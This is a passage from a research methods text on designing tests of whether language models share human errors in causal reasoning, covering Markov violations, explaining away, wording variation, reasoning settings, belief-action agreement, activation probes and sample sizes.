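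Repeating a question in the same words is less informative than rewording it. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question several times, but a model could still change its answer when the wording changes.

Asking a causal question in both directions can reveal answers based on association. Allein and colleagues asked models "Does X cause Y?", "Does Y cause X?" and "Is Y caused by X?", and concluded that the models judged causal links mainly by association.

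The answer scale can also create an apparent error. Suppose a model gives higher numbers whenever a prompt lists more things as present. It will rate "fever" higher when the patient has a cough, which looks like a positive Markov violation, but it will also rate "no fever" higher. Half of the prompts should therefore ask how likely the target is to be absent. When the tester converts those answers into probabilities of fever, the artefact changes sign and cancels out across the two halves, while a real belief that fever and cough go together remains.

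### Quick answers and written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning may treat the question as a textbook calculation, which can hide how it judges causes when nothing prompts it to calculate.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, show that the amount of reasoning can matter. They gave people and models equivalent instructions for a game with four buttons. One button turned red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players tried buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then named the unusual one. The researchers tested eight models with both low and high reasoning. More reasoning cut the losses from drawing wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but cut the losses from choosing uninformative buttons by only 3.0.

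A test should score the direction of a model's bias as well as its size, because models can err in the opposite direction from humans. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models on six cognitive biases while varying the limit on their reasoning. Only anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls an answer towards it, appeared in the human direction. Four of the other five biases ran the opposite way in every model. Models therefore don't necessarily start with a human error and then reason their way out of it.

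More reasoning doesn't guarantee more consistent answers, either. Potash's two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

A tester should ask every question at the model's lowest reasoning setting and again at its normal setting, and report the results separately. The tester should also record how many tokens the model used, because a higher limit doesn't always produce more reasoning. If the written reasoning mentions Bayes' rule or explaining away, the model has probably recognized the problem. The absence of these terms is only weak evidence that it didn't, because written reasoning doesn't always describe how a model reached its answer.

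### Stated beliefs and choices

A model may state one belief and act on another. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a maze where the model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three cases the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to move into it.

The researchers also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. In the decisions for which they had reports of the model's beliefs, this preference changed 682 times. At least one of six reports about the maze changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of those cases. Most changes in the preferred move therefore didn't come from the model correcting a fact it had reported or starting to get one wrong.

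In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found much closer agreement in more capable models. They asked 16 kinds of question about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf and social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test a patient. For the most capable models, a single number representing the model's belief in each case predicted most of its answers and decisions well. The probabilities these models stated were relatively good measures of that number.

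These results are compatible, because Okcu and colleagues studied one fairly small model that had to plan a route, whereas each decision in Smolin and Wilder's study depended on one uncertain fact. Causal judgments are more like those decisions than like route planning, so stated probabilities are a reasonable main measure for capable models. A tester should still check them against the model's choices.

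A test can vary the probability at which an action becomes worthwhile. Suppose a model has to decide whether to give patients with the virus a drug that is worth giving only if the chance of fever is above .80. In the earlier example, the correct chance is .78 with or without a cough, so the model should not treat either kind of patient. The mutation sampler, with eight samples, gives .83 with a cough and .77 without, so a model that reasoned the same way would treat only patients with a cough. When the story gives no numbers, the tester has to try several thresholds to find where the model's decision changes for each kind of patient. Varying the threshold also avoids the problem with forced choices between equally likely options.

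### What can "implicit" mean for a model?

Researchers can infer a model's implicit causal beliefs from its judgments, as they do with people. If one causal diagram predicts how a model answers new questions and makes new choices, it is useful to describe the model as believing that diagram, however the model works internally.

| Measure | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A single number | A direct comparison with people | Depends on wording, and may come from a calculation |
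| Token probabilities | The spread of likely answers from one run | Not always available, and may be extreme |
| Choices in a task | Whether the belief guides action | Also depend on goals and attitudes to risk |
| Internal activations | Information missing from the answer | Need access to the model, and may not affect its behaviour |

Token probabilities, the chances a model gives to each possible next piece of text, are not necessarily a better measure of its belief than the number it writes. Kumar and colleagues found that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were often extreme, so the confidence calculated from them was frequently close to 1 whether or not the answer was correct.

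In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained a probe, a simple program that predicts an answer from a model's activations. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They tested the probe on 80 questions whose stories contradicted common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models, at least 97% of the probe's predictions matched the answer that the story supported. The models themselves gave that answer only 35% to 53% of the time.

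The researchers trained the probe only on questions that agreed with common sense, so it hadn't seen the unusual stories. Probes trained on randomly shuffled answers did much worse. Pushing one model's activations along the direction the probe had identified hardly changed the model's answers, but copying in the whole internal state from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of its 42 wrong answers. The information was present, and some of the internal state affected the answers, but the probe's direction alone didn't control them.

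Similarly, Okcu and colleagues could tell from the activations how firmly the model had settled on a move, but the edits they tried rarely steered it to a chosen one. One kind of edit produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random edit. Adding a sentence that said the model's second choice was correct changed its preference in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how firmly it preferred its first choice.

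*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) provides stronger evidence that models use a structure they have represented internally. A model read long sequences generated from a network shaped like either a grid or a ring. Copying activations from one kind of prompt to the other shifted the model's predictions towards the first network, even for connections that never appeared in the second prompt. However, these networks describe only which items are neighbours, not causes and effects.

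Ding and Zhang's probe also recovers much less than a causal diagram, since it decodes only the answer to one causal question. None of these studies recovers a complete causal diagram from activations and shows that the model uses it to make judgments. For now, activations are best treated as extra evidence about models whose internals researchers can access.

### A complete design

Each story should involve three unfamiliar features that are clearly either present or absent. For example:

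> Some deep-sea worms have a tarvin gland. The gland causes blue spots. It also causes a hard shell through a separate process. Either process can fail while the other works.

In the inhibitory version, the gland prevents a hard shell. A typical question is "This worm has the gland and a hard shell. Out of 100 worms like it, how many have blue spots?" The matching question describes a worm with the gland but no hard shell. The sentence about separate processes makes it less reasonable to assume that one hidden fault affects both features.

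Each story has 12 versions. It appears in all three causal structures, both with all links generative and with one link inhibitory. Half of the versions also state that other things can cause these features, because the usual prompts don't specify this.

In questions about observing, a biologist finds a feature present or absent, while in questions about acting, the biologist has added or removed it. In the table, a feature that "varies" is present in one question and absent in another.

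| Structure | Should make no difference | Observing and acting should differ | Observing and acting should agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, A → B → C | C, when B is present and A varies | A, when B varies | C, when A varies |
| Common cause, A ← B → C | C, when B is present and A varies | C, when A varies | C, when B varies |
| Common effect, A → B ← C | A, when B is unknown and C varies | A, when B varies | B, when C varies |

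The last column catches a model that gives cautious answers to every question about an action. The questions in the first column also come in a version that leaves the varying feature unknown, which allows the check for contradictions. Two more questions, about the common effect, measure explaining away. The test has 34 different questions in total, or 136 when each is asked with both types of link and both instructions.

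The next table shows what three accounts predict. Under simple association, a feature seems more likely when more of the others are present. The mutation sampler's numbers are for eight samples, with the base rates of .50, strengths of .67 and leak of .33 used earlier. An equally strong inhibitory link gives the same numbers with the opposite sign, because swapping "present" and "absent" for one feature turns one system into the other.

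| Measure | Correct reasoning | Simple association | Mutation sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| MV, chain or common cause, all links generative | 0 | Positive | Positive (.06) |
| **MV, chain or common cause, one link inhibitory** | **0** | **Positive** | **Negative (−.06)** |
| MV, common effect, all links generative | 0 | Positive | Positive (.18) |
| MV, common effect, one link inhibitory | 0 | Positive | Negative (−.18) |
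| EA, common effect, all links generative | Positive (.16) | Negative | Weaker (.06) |
| Influence of an effect set by an action on its cause | 0 | Same as when observed | Small remainder |
| Change in EA when the story mentions other causes | Falls | None | Falls |

The "small remainder" assumes that people still start from the system's usual typical states after an action has cut one of its links.

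The row in bold is the most informative because each of the three accounts predicts a different result. When a link is inhibitory, people's violations change sign, as the sampler predicts. A model that has only learned that related things occur together should still show a positive violation. A reversal doesn't prove that a model samples, since it could also come from learned associations that include whether each link is generative or inhibitory.

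The test needs strong inhibitory links. Rehder and Davis suggested that violations shrank with two inhibitory links because people thought those links were weaker. The questions about direct causes and effects in the last column of the design table would show whether a model also treats inhibitory links as weaker.

The prediction table leaves out explaining away when one cause is inhibitory, because the correct answer depends on how the causes combine. Suppose a drug blocks any fever with the same probability, whatever caused it. Among patients who still have a fever, whether someone took the drug is then unrelated to whether they have the virus, so EA should be zero. If the causes instead combine by the logistic rule, EA should be negative.

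The human group should read the same text as the models, without a diagram, and type numbers instead of moving a slider. Each person could answer one pair of questions for each combination of structure and link type, with a different story each time and other questions in between. The models should get each question separately, and also the same sequences people get, each in a single conversation. Testing people in person would help keep them from asking a chatbot.

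### How many wordings?

The number of wordings matters more than the number of runs. If a model's MV varies across wordings with a standard deviation of .20, the average over 100 wordings has a standard error of .20 / √100, or .02. The 95% margin of error is then about .04.

Suppose MV also varies by .10 when the tester repeats the same wording. The table shows different ways to divide 1,000 runs. Each run includes both questions needed to calculate MV.

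| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | .20 |
| 10 | 100 | .06 |
| 100 | 10 | .02 |
| 1,000 | 1 | .007 |

A test should use many wordings, because even 1,000 runs of one wording give almost no information about how the model would answer others. Running 100 wordings once each takes a tenth as many runs and gives a standard error of about .022. New wordings should include new stories, because rephrasing one story many times keeps any peculiarity of that story.

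A standard deviation of .20 is a cautious guess. In Potash's study, the gap between the probabilities a model reached in two different ways varied with wording by about 4 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, when the probabilities were near 50%. A tester should first estimate this variation in a small pilot study.

Showing that a model makes no error takes more wordings than detecting a large error. Suppose the tester counts an MV within .05 of zero as no error, and requires the whole 95% interval to fall inside that range. With a standard error of .02, a model with no violation would pass only about 40% of the time. Raising this to 80% requires a standard error of about .015, which takes roughly 170 wordings with many runs of each, or 210 with one run of each.

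With 210 stories, the full design has 28,560 questions. At the prices and prompt lengths in Potash's study, one run would cost about $10 to $1,300, depending on the model.

The human group also has to be large enough. With 48 people, as in the existing baseline, the margin of error for the difference between a model's MV and people's would be about .06, even if the model's standard error were .015. With 200 people, it would be about .04.

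### Shared error, different error or no error?

The tester should set the rules for these verdicts before seeing the answers. In the examples below, people have an MV of .10 when all links are generative and −.10 when one is inhibitory. The model's results have a margin of error of .03.

| Model's MV, all generative | Model's MV, one inhibitory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| .09 | −.11 | Shared error |
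| .09 | .08 | Different error, consistent with simple association |
| −.10 | .09 | Different error, opposite to people's |
| .00 | .01 | No error |
| .03 | −.03 | Unclear: more wordings needed |

A model can share one human error without sharing another, so the tester should judge each causal structure separately. For explaining away, the tester should measure how far each group falls short of the amount its own fitted net implies, then compare those shortfalls.

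If a model shares a human error, its answers should also match people's in finer detail. Rehder and Davis's students gave one effect an average probability of 85.0% when they knew that the common cause was present but knew nothing about the other effect. Learning that the other effect was absent lowered this by 12.5 points, but learning that it was present raised it by only 5.0. When the common cause was absent, the two changes were almost equal in size. A model that reproduced this pattern would resemble people more closely than one that matched only their average violation.

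Testers should also report when the error occurs. If a model makes it only at the lowest reasoning setting, the model shares the human error in quick answers but can correct it with more reasoning. If the error appears in the model's numerical answers but not in its choices, the problem may be how it reports probabilities. An error that appears in both, across new stories and wordings, is much better evidence of a mistaken causal belief.
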